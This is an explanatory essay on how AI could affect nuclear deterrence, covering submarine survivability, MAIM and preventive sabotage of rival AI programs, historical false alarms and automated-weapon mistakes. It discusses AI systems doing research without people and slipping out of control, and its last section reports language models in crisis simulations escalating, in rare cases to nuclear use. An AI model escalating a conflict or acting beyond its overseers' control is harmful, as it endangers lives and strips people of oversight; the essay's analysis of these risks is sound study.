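Suppose Avala has ten missile submarines at sea and Brenna has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so at least one survives 65% of the time. If Brenna's chance against each submarine rises to 99%, at least one survives about 10% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take a success rate of about 99.9% against each. Larger forces are harder to eliminate. With 100 mobile launchers, even a 99% success rate against each leaves a 63% chance that at least one survives. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* warns that if only one submarine is on alert patrol, losing it could eliminate the whole sea-based force.

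In practice the failures would be correlated. Brenna would probably hunt all ten submarines with the same software, trained on similar recordings, and send its orders over the same network. A decoy that fooled the software once could fool it every time. If Brenna's method worked perfectly 90% of the time and failed completely otherwise, each submarine would still have a 90% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that at least one survived would drop from 65% to 10%. When the method failed, though, all ten would survive and could retaliate.

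Shared failures also limit what better software can achieve. Suppose Brenna's method succeeds against each submarine 99.9% of the time if it works as designed, but there is a 5% chance that Avala has a countermeasure that defeats it completely. The chance that at least one submarine survives is then about 6%. Perfecting the software would reduce that chance only to 5%.

Before trusting any such figure, Brenna's leaders would need to know how many submarines are at sea, whether any contacts are decoys and how Avala's crews will behave in a crisis. They could learn some of this in peacetime, as the US Navy did when it practiced following Soviet submarines. But 30 successes in 30 exercises are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. They would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. Even then, Avala could change its tactics on the first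 day of a war. Winter-Levy adds that nobody can test a simultaneous attack on an entire nuclear force in advance.

### Stopping what is left

Missile defenses are much more likely to stop every incoming warhead if a first strike has already destroyed most of the arsenal. Suppose Brenna can make two attempts to intercept each warhead, and each attempt works 80% of the time. Its defenses would then stop 96% of warheads. If only two warheads survive Brenna's first strike, the chance of stopping both is 92%. If a single surviving submarine launches 80, the chance of stopping them all is about 4%.

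Press thinks defenses are becoming good enough to "mop up" a few survivors. He points to new American naval radars that are 35 times as sensitive as older ones, which let each ship protect a larger area and give it time to fire again if the first interceptor misses. AI could help by predicting a missile's path or telling warheads from decoys. But Winter-Levy notes that AI would have to learn from data about a rival's decoys, and the rival can hide that data or mislead observers during missile tests. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. He said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

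A government can also build weapons that avoid missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a large warhead across the ocean to an enemy's coast. Geist and Lohn see it as a response to Russian fears about American counterforce and missile defense, and say that progress in AI made the necessary autonomy possible.

### Whether hiders can keep up

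In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that more accurate weapons and better sensing were making it harder for countries to protect and hide their arsenals. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Critics replied in a letter published by the American Physical Society that Lieber and Press had not compared how new technology could help countries hide their forces with how it could help others find them. A country hiding its forces might use autonomous vehicles, for example, or electronic warfare against networked sensors. Lalwani cites Edward Geist's view that AI-aided deception could offset gains in surveillance, a point also raised at the RAND workshops.

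Press says skeptics tend to examine one immature sensor at a time, whereas militaries hunting for nuclear forces combine many sensors and study a rival's habits for years. This is a fair criticism of the mobile missile research in *Hide and Seek*, which reached its conclusion about radar satellites, because an attacker would also have drones and intercepted signals. Stefanick comes closer to a full comparison for submarines, and his finding favors the side hiding them. But much of the evidence is secret, and Press himself says that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely.

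Countries that hide their nuclear forces also need time to respond to better detection. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the assurance of retaliation. Winter-Levy accepts that a dangerous period could open if one country's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt. Rivals would notice thousands of new ocean sensors or a vast missile defense system, but they might not notice a better program for analyzing data the country already collects. Such a program seems more dangerous to mobile missiles, which satellites already photograph, than to submarines in the open ocean, where sensors may record no usable signal. But rivals could use netting and decoys without advanced AI, and the country with the new program would have to test it and decide whether to trust it.

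### When governments only believe they are vulnerable

A government may act on a mistaken belief that its nuclear forces are vulnerable. Suppose Brenna has a 50% chance of destroying each of Avala's ten submarines. At least one would then survive 99.9% of the time. If Avala's admirals wrongly believe that Brenna's chance of destroying each submarine is 99%, they will think they have only about a 10% chance of being able to retaliate. Brenna would find it hard to reassure them, because it would have to show what its software cannot do.

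Geist and Lohn suggest that a tracking system that nearly works might be even more dangerous than a fully working one. One reason may be that it frightens a rival into acting while leaving that rival enough weapons to retaliate. The system's owner may also be tempted to demand concessions in a crisis on the strength of its suspected ability to disarm the rival.

Fear can lead governments to build more weapons. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The United States is expanding its missile defenses, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal. AI is at most one cause of these developments. The institute attributes the failure to extend the treaty largely to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear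 buildup.

They can also plan to launch on warning. Russia once intended to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely more on mobile ones. Geist and Lohn think that fears for the mobile missiles helped persuade it to invest in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat. The silos would probably not survive an attack without a defense system, and that system might fail, so Russia has an incentive to launch while an attack is still under way. If Geist and Lohn are right, fear of improved tracking helped push Russia toward a force that gives its leaders less time to check an alarm.

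A government that expects to lose contact with its forces, perhaps through a cyberattack, might let lower-ranking officers launch without further orders. British submarines already carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Giving officers authority to launch during a crisis would be riskier, because they could misread events while the government could still correct them. Winter-Levy also warns that driving launchers faster or communicating with them less, both sensible ways to hide them, would increase the risk of accidents.

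Press believes that governments can avoid launch on warning and large buildups by combining hardened weapons with mobile ones, so that no single advance exposes the whole force. He is less confident that equal arms cuts will help. When only nuclear weapons could destroy silos, such cuts reduced both the targets and the weapons that could attack them. But a nuclear treaty would not limit conventional missiles that can destroy silos. If it left Avala and Brenna with 50 silos each, each side would have fewer targets to hit, with no limit on the conventional missiles it could use.

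## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI program

Better tracking software would threaten the weapons Avala already has. Some analysts worry about a larger change, in which Brenna gets so far ahead in AI that it can invent new weapons faster than Avala can respond to them. Avala's leaders might then consider attacking Brenna's AI program. Such an attack would be preventive, since it would be based on what Brenna could do later and not on signs that Brenna was about to strike.

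### How a lead in AI could become decisive

The worry concerns AI systems more capable than today's. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could build missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons that no rival could match, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think the country's main advantage would be how fast it could develop the next weapon, whatever it had already built.

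They expect such a lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. One critique they answer, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since they are probably only months apart. But a small lead could grow quickly. Suppose Brenna is six months ahead when its research speeds up tenfold. By the time Avala reaches the same point, Brenna has done what would once have been five years of work. A promise to use the results peacefully would not reassure Avala much, because even if Brenna meant it, Brenna might lose control of its system.

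Others doubt that any lead would be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not give any country a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defense, partly because nobody could test either realistically. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to improve unevenly across fields, with many gains taking years to matter because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to manufacture products. Still, Avala could lose the province and much of its influence even if it kept its nuclear deterrent.

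### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed that fear of falling behind could restrain the AI race. It argued that any great power would sabotage the program of a rival that pursued AI dominance, and that governments expecting this would be less willing to pursue it. The paper called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

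Avala would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage to learn what Brenna is training and where it keeps its chips. It could then covertly sabotage the program, for example by having a hacker or an insider corrupt a training run so that the finished model performs badly. Brenna's engineers might think they had made a mistake. If Brenna pressed on, Avala could openly shut down data centers with a cyberattack. The last step is physical attack, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes as strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that advanced AI needs. Each step does more damage and is harder to deny, and each is a warning to Brenna that worse may follow.

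Hendrycks and Khoja think AI programs are currently easy to sabotage. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

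Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) want governments to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, and to avoid fortifying data centers in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. They aim to gain some years to negotiate a more stable arrangement, so MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence permanently.

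### When an attack would pay

Suppose Avala's leaders expect to keep 50% of what is in dispute with Brenna, but only 10% if Brenna's AI program succeeds. They would lose 20% by attacking the program, including the damage from any retaliation. Let *q* be the chance that the program succeeds if Avala leaves it alone, and *s* the chance that an attack stops it.

If Avala does nothing, its expected share is 50 − 40*q*. If it attacks, the program succeeds with probability *q*(1 − *s*), so Avala expects 50 − 40*q*(1 − *s*), minus the 20 it loses by attacking. Attacking therefore leaves Avala better off on average only if 40*qs* exceeds 20, which means *q* times *s* must exceed 0.5. An attack that works half the time is never worthwhile, even if Brenna's program is certain to succeed. One that works 90% of the time is worthwhile only if the program's chance of success is above about 56%.

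The threshold is the loss Avala would suffer by attacking divided by the loss it hopes to prevent. Covert sabotage that set Avala back only 4% would be worthwhile whenever *q* times *s* exceeded 0.1. Avala might try it against a program with a 40% chance of success even if the sabotage worked only 30% of the time. Bombing that provoked a nuclear reply would set Avala back far more than the 40% at stake, so it would not be worthwhile at any odds. Avala would therefore be tempted to take the early steps of the ladder, but a threat to take the last step would be hard to believe.

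Avala's leaders also have to guess both numbers. Suppose an attack would work 80% of the time and the program's true chance of success is 30%, but Avala's analysts put it at 70%. They multiply 80% by 70%, get 0.56, and recommend attacking. The true figure is 0.24, so Avala would lose about twice as much by attacking as it would save. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise warns that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack.

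The model assumes that an attack would stop Brenna's program permanently, which overstates the benefit of attacking. Brenna would keep its scientists and could rebuild. If the attack only delayed the program by two years, Avala would gain only what it could do in that time, such as catching up or negotiating a limit.

### What should provoke an attack

It is much harder to say what a rival would have to do in its laboratories to justify an attack than to recognize an invasion. This is one of the main objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND. They see no obvious threshold, and doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

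Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threshold should be the intelligence recursion. They say disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing its successors without people. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could choose an earlier threshold if inspections allowed it.

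Proponents of deterring rival AI programs argue that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious within minutes, whereas a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own, would be harder to see because it would happen inside a company's computers. It could also arrive gradually, as people supervised less and less of the work, so two governments that agreed on the definition might still disagree about whether a rival had met it.

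Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to tell how far a rival's AI program has advanced. Satellites can photograph a data center but cannot show whether the program inside has just made a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a state that plans to attack when a rival reaches a certain level of progress needs to measure that progress more than a state that plans to wait. They argue more convincingly that fear of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise probably refuse.

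### Whether sabotage would stop the program

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Spreading the computing over more sites would lower *s* further, though dispersal probably protects an AI program less than it protects a nuclear force. One surviving submarine can still destroy cities, but one surviving data center would train a large model slowly, so Avala could set Brenna back a long way without finding every site. But a trained model is a file that Brenna can copy, and bombing data centers would not destroy a copy kept elsewhere.

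The threat may also be too weak to deter. Rehman and colleagues point out that a country that halts its program loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, namely the program. Suppose Brenna gets 50% if it holds back and 90% if its program succeeds. Avala's sabotage works 80% of the time, and the program is sure to succeed otherwise. By racing, Brenna gets 50% with probability 0.8 and 90% with probability 0.2, an average of 58%. It should race unless it would lose more than 8 percentage points from racing and being sabotaged.

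Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is mostly about raising that cost. Brenna would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked, leaving less for research. Tying the threats to the riskiest methods might steer Brenna toward safer ones. If it ignored repeated warnings and fortified its program anyway, other countries would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a government expecting all this would still race whatever the consequences. They may be right, but Rehman and colleagues add a reason to race faster. A country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks may then be able to prevent the attack, which also encourages its rival to strike early.

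### Retaliation by the victim

Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM is preemptive. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the criticisms that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and that nobody may know who carried out the sabotage, since the sabotage disables the program whoever is responsible.

But their answer leaves out how the victim would respond. If Avala bombs Brenna's data centers, Brenna will still have nuclear weapons and a public that wants revenge. Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, since peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, while MAIM requires both sides to keep one ready. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a government going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.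 Officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack but also less careful about losing control of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that resisting it is self-defense. Brenna could also call its own AI program self-defense if it feared that Avala would achieve dominance first.

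Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, so it may make sabotage more common. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could all remain covert, which weakens any threat to punish them. Secrecy also endangers innocent rivals, because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons and Brenna might blame Avala for a failure that Brenna itself caused.

No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI program to stop it from gaining a decisive lead, so the debate about MAIM rests on argument and analogy. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the comparison does not show how the United States and China would treat each other. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of technologists'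 hype about AI and deterrence.

### RAND's work on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They judged war unlikely overall, but more likely if a country was trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it was trying to prevent one. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reports the same result. In the simple model, this may be because a country that already has AGI knows that it can be built, and so would put a higher value on *q*. Its new weapons might also reduce its losses in an attack and make the attack more likely to work. The danger would then come from the leader as well as from frightened countries behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja still worry about the countries that are behind, and suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright war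 if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' programs or stealing their models.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND study that explaining powerful AI to leaders could raise the risk of war if believing in it makes them more likely to attack, though keeping them ignorant hardly seems wise either. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a milder version of this effect in RAND exercises about the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences.

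Formal models of the AGI race disagree about whether shared danger produces restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts with a nuclear first strike, which is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *I* is the upfront cost, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance of disarming the rival. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 120 when the strike has a 50% chance of success. At a 10% chance, it must exceed 1,000, which is why secure second-strike forces deter so well. In the AGI race, the model assumes that the winner dominates completely and the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too, so holding back does not protect a country from that disaster.

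That result depends heavily on the winner gaining complete dominance. If Fearon is right, the loser would keep its nuclear weapons and could still deter the winner from the worst uses of its power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) models a race in which each country is better off racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that accumulate as the race continues, including misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

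### Making an attack less tempting

Several proposals from 2026 try to remove the reasons for attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that American leaders show rivals that they would not use a decisive advantage to trample them. In the model, this could work without perfect trust. If Avala expected to keep 30% after Brenna's success, instead of 10%, an attack could prevent a loss of only 20%, which is as much as Avala would lose by attacking, so it would never come out ahead. But it would be hard to convince Avala of this, and Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would take no comfort from such American assurances.

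Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each improved its intelligence gathering and kept up in AI. He emphasizes resilience most, including dispersing and hardening data centers and preparing society for AI-assisted terrorism and cyberattacks. He expects those smaller dangers to appear well before any sudden shift in power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for a sturdier AI industry and better ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Its strategy is not meant to win or slow the AI race.

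Mazarr and the defenders of MAIM disagree most sharply about fortification. Mazarr thinks protected programs calm both sides because neither can hope to destroy the other's. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that an opaque, heavily fortified race would cause panic. The model supports Mazarr's view once the fortifications exist, but it also shows that building them can provoke an attack. Suppose Brenna's program has a 70% chance of success. Avala is better off attacking if an attack has an 80% chance of working, but not if fortifications cut that chance to 40%. Avala would therefore have a reason to attack before Brenna finished building them, unless both countries were fortifying at about the same pace or Brenna had given Avala some reason to expect a tolerable share afterward.

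## What past false alarms and automated weapons show

No government is publicly known to have gone to war on an AI system's advice. But warning computers have several times reported missiles that did not exist, and air defense crews have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. Records of these events show how people behave when they have minutes to decide whether to trust a machine's output.

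### Missiles that existed only on screens

In the 1970s the United States linked its warning satellites and radars to computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an alarm on 3 October 1979, when the warning system indicated that a submarine off Oregon had fired a missile. The Pentagon phoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

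A larger false alarm followed on 9 November. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live warning display. The simulated attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The archive links Odom's calls to the November alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

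The June alarm began with a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centers a message giving the number of missiles detected, partly to check that the line was working. The number was normally zero, but the failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. At about 2:26 in the morning, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. The command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD said its sensors had detected nothing, and officers at the other centers could see data from some of those sensors. But more false numbers appeared, and over 20 minutes into the alarm the Pentagon's duty officer still called in more senior commanders. The alert lasted about half an hour. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the computers produced almost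 identical information three days later, and that some crews started their engines again.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, warned Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but argued that "human safeguards" would prevent anyone from taking an irreversible step. People did stop every one of these alarms, but the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks they might have reacted more dangerously if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that real Soviet launches had set off a high-level conference less than three months before the June alarm, because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

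American safeguards also could not control how Soviet officers would interpret bombers preparing to take off. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet system had equally good safeguards.

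### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, at a time of year when the sun, the base and the satellite lined up.

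Petrov judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody starts a nuclear war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellites and that ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. He knew the satellites' weaknesses well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time working on the system's software, which had entered service before it was fully ready.

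His argument about numbers happened to suit this fault. It would not have exposed the larger American false alarms, which showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, and it could have led him to dismiss a small but real attack on Soviet leaders. His knowledge of the software was a better safeguard, but many duty officers would not have had it. Forden and colleagues report that, in Petrov's view, investigators later tried to blame him instead of admitting that the system had flaws, which would be unlikely to encourage other officers to speak up.

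The popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm. As far as outsiders can reconstruct Soviet plans, leaders would also have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating. Petrov still had to decide without knowing what his superiors would do.

### How much to believe an alarm

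Probability was on Petrov's side too. Suppose Brenna has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking on a given day. Avala's warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 270 years, Avala should expect roughly one real attack and 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%.

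If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, Avala would expect about one false alarm for every real attack. An alarm would then be real about half the time, still well short of the 80% threshold in the earlier first-strike example. To reach that threshold, the system could give only one false alarm in about 400,000 quiet days, or 1,100 years, which is too long for anyone to confirm the rate by observing the system.

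The American system did far worse for a while, producing five false warnings between October 1979 and early June 1980, including one on 28 May that lasted only seconds. Those months are famous because they were so bad, so they are not a guide to the normal rate. But Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Officers who get used to false alarms may be slow to recognize a real attack.

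A second source of evidence can help more than improving the first. Suppose Avala's satellites and radars each have the same error rates as the original system and fail independently. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and an alarm from both would be real about 91% of the time. The extra screens in June 1980 didn't provide this protection, because the same NORAD computer supplied their false numbers. AI software that merged satellite and radar data into one assessment could also remove this protection, unless officers could still see each source separately.

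The calculation also depends on how likely an attack is before the alarm sounds. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system alone is real about 91% of the time. Frightened leaders might assume a risk that high when it was really 1 in 100,000. They would then believe the alarm was 91% likely to be real when the true figure was about 1%. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 were not in a war scare that made an attack seem likely, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would have behaved during one.

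### The person in Perimeter

A government can avoid acting on an alarm by waiting until nuclear weapons explode, but someone must then survive to order retaliation. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, in case an attack killed the leaders before they could give that order. Blair (1993) described a "doomsday machine" that would automatically launch thousands of warheads if the top commanders were dead or cut off.

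In other accounts, people had to act at both the start and the end of the process. Leaders who feared an attack first had to turn the system on. It then monitored for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, using a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). If it found such evidence, it checked its communication links to the General Staff. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* says that if the links still worked and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the journalist David Hoffman's account that those officers could then launch command rockets,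 which would transmit launch orders to nuclear missiles in their silos.

The National Security Archive calls Perimeter semi-automatic and notes that only Russian records could clarify how it developed. If Hoffman's account is right, the system was much harder to set off by mistake than a warning computer, because a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds would not have shaken the ground or cut the lines to Moscow. Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders more willing to wait, since they could turn it on during an uncertain alarm without launching anything. But they kept it secret, so it could not make their threat of retaliation more believable to Washington.

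RAND still lists a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three ways a nuclear war could start by accident. The officers in the bunker would have been a weaker safeguard than Petrov. He could consider the radar data and talk to his superiors by phone, while the bunker crew would have had evidence of explosions, an authorization given in advance and no contact with anyone who might have corrected them. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, later had grave doubts about the systems he had spent his career perfecting.

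### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airfield that fighter jets also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system. Aegis had correctly tracked the plane climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor.

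The mistake began when an operator matched the plane with an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew now expected an attack. One man repeatedly called out that the plane was descending toward them, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air defense adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The plane was at about 13,000 feet when the ship fired, and passed through 7,800 only as it fell. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had seen it at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat.

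American commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't, because the captain had less than five minutes to decide and had several other reasons to suspect an attack. The investigation found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

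Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) use the case in *What is Human in Judgment* to illustrate algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice in favor of their own judgment. They write that Aegis had identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected this. But Crowe stated that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew seem to have trusted one another's reports without looking at the data, and the captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. *The Vicennes incident* examines another possible cause, a mix-up between the computer's track numbers for Flight 655 and a second aircraft. If that happened, someone may have read out accurate figures for the wrong plane.

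During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defense system made the opposite mistake. The Patriot can track, classify and engage targets largely automatically. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. Its software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Ten days later the system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

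The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the problem partly to procedures suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate was likely to cause a fatal mistake. A rule of always trusting the machine helped kill the Tornado's crew, even though the same rule might have saved the passengers on Flight 655.

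### What carries over to machines that reason

There are few such cases, and they are not a fair sample. People remember the nuclear alarms because they seemed to come close to disaster, and the shootdowns because they were disasters. Crews who correctly trusted or overruled a machine on an ordinary day left much less of a record. The fact that none of the nuclear alarms led to war is also weak evidence that the systems were safe. If each of the six false alarms described here had a 10% chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all six without one would still have been 53%.

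The machines were also much simpler than current AI models. Even so, Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and NORAD's commander said they could not reproduce the exact failure of November 1979 either. An AI model's mistakes would be even harder to trace, because its answer can change with the wording of a question or the mix of reports it receives.

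NORAD's screens also showed numbers without any supporting argument. In June 1980 different command centers saw different numbers, which suggested a malfunction. A language model asked to summarize the same data might have combined the conflicting numbers into one plausible account. In Petrov's case, a model might also have generated a rebuttal to his objection, for example that five missiles could be enough for an opening strike on Soviet command posts. He would then have had only minutes to find a flaw in the argument.

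The same abilities could have helped on the Vincennes. Five days before the shootdown, the American command in the Gulf sent its ships a flight schedule that included Flight 655, which left 27 minutes late that day. A program that could reason about the schedule, the air corridor and the steady climb might have told the captain that the plane was probably a delayed airliner. He would still have had to trust the program over the officers he had trained with, one of whom was shouting that the plane was descending toward the ship.

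## How AI models behave in simulated crises

A language model can advise a president on how to respond to a missile attack, whereas NORAD's computers in 1979 could only report one. Outsiders cannot observe such advice being given in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers assign models the role of a leader or an adviser in a simulated one.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran an early crisis simulation in which language models led invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

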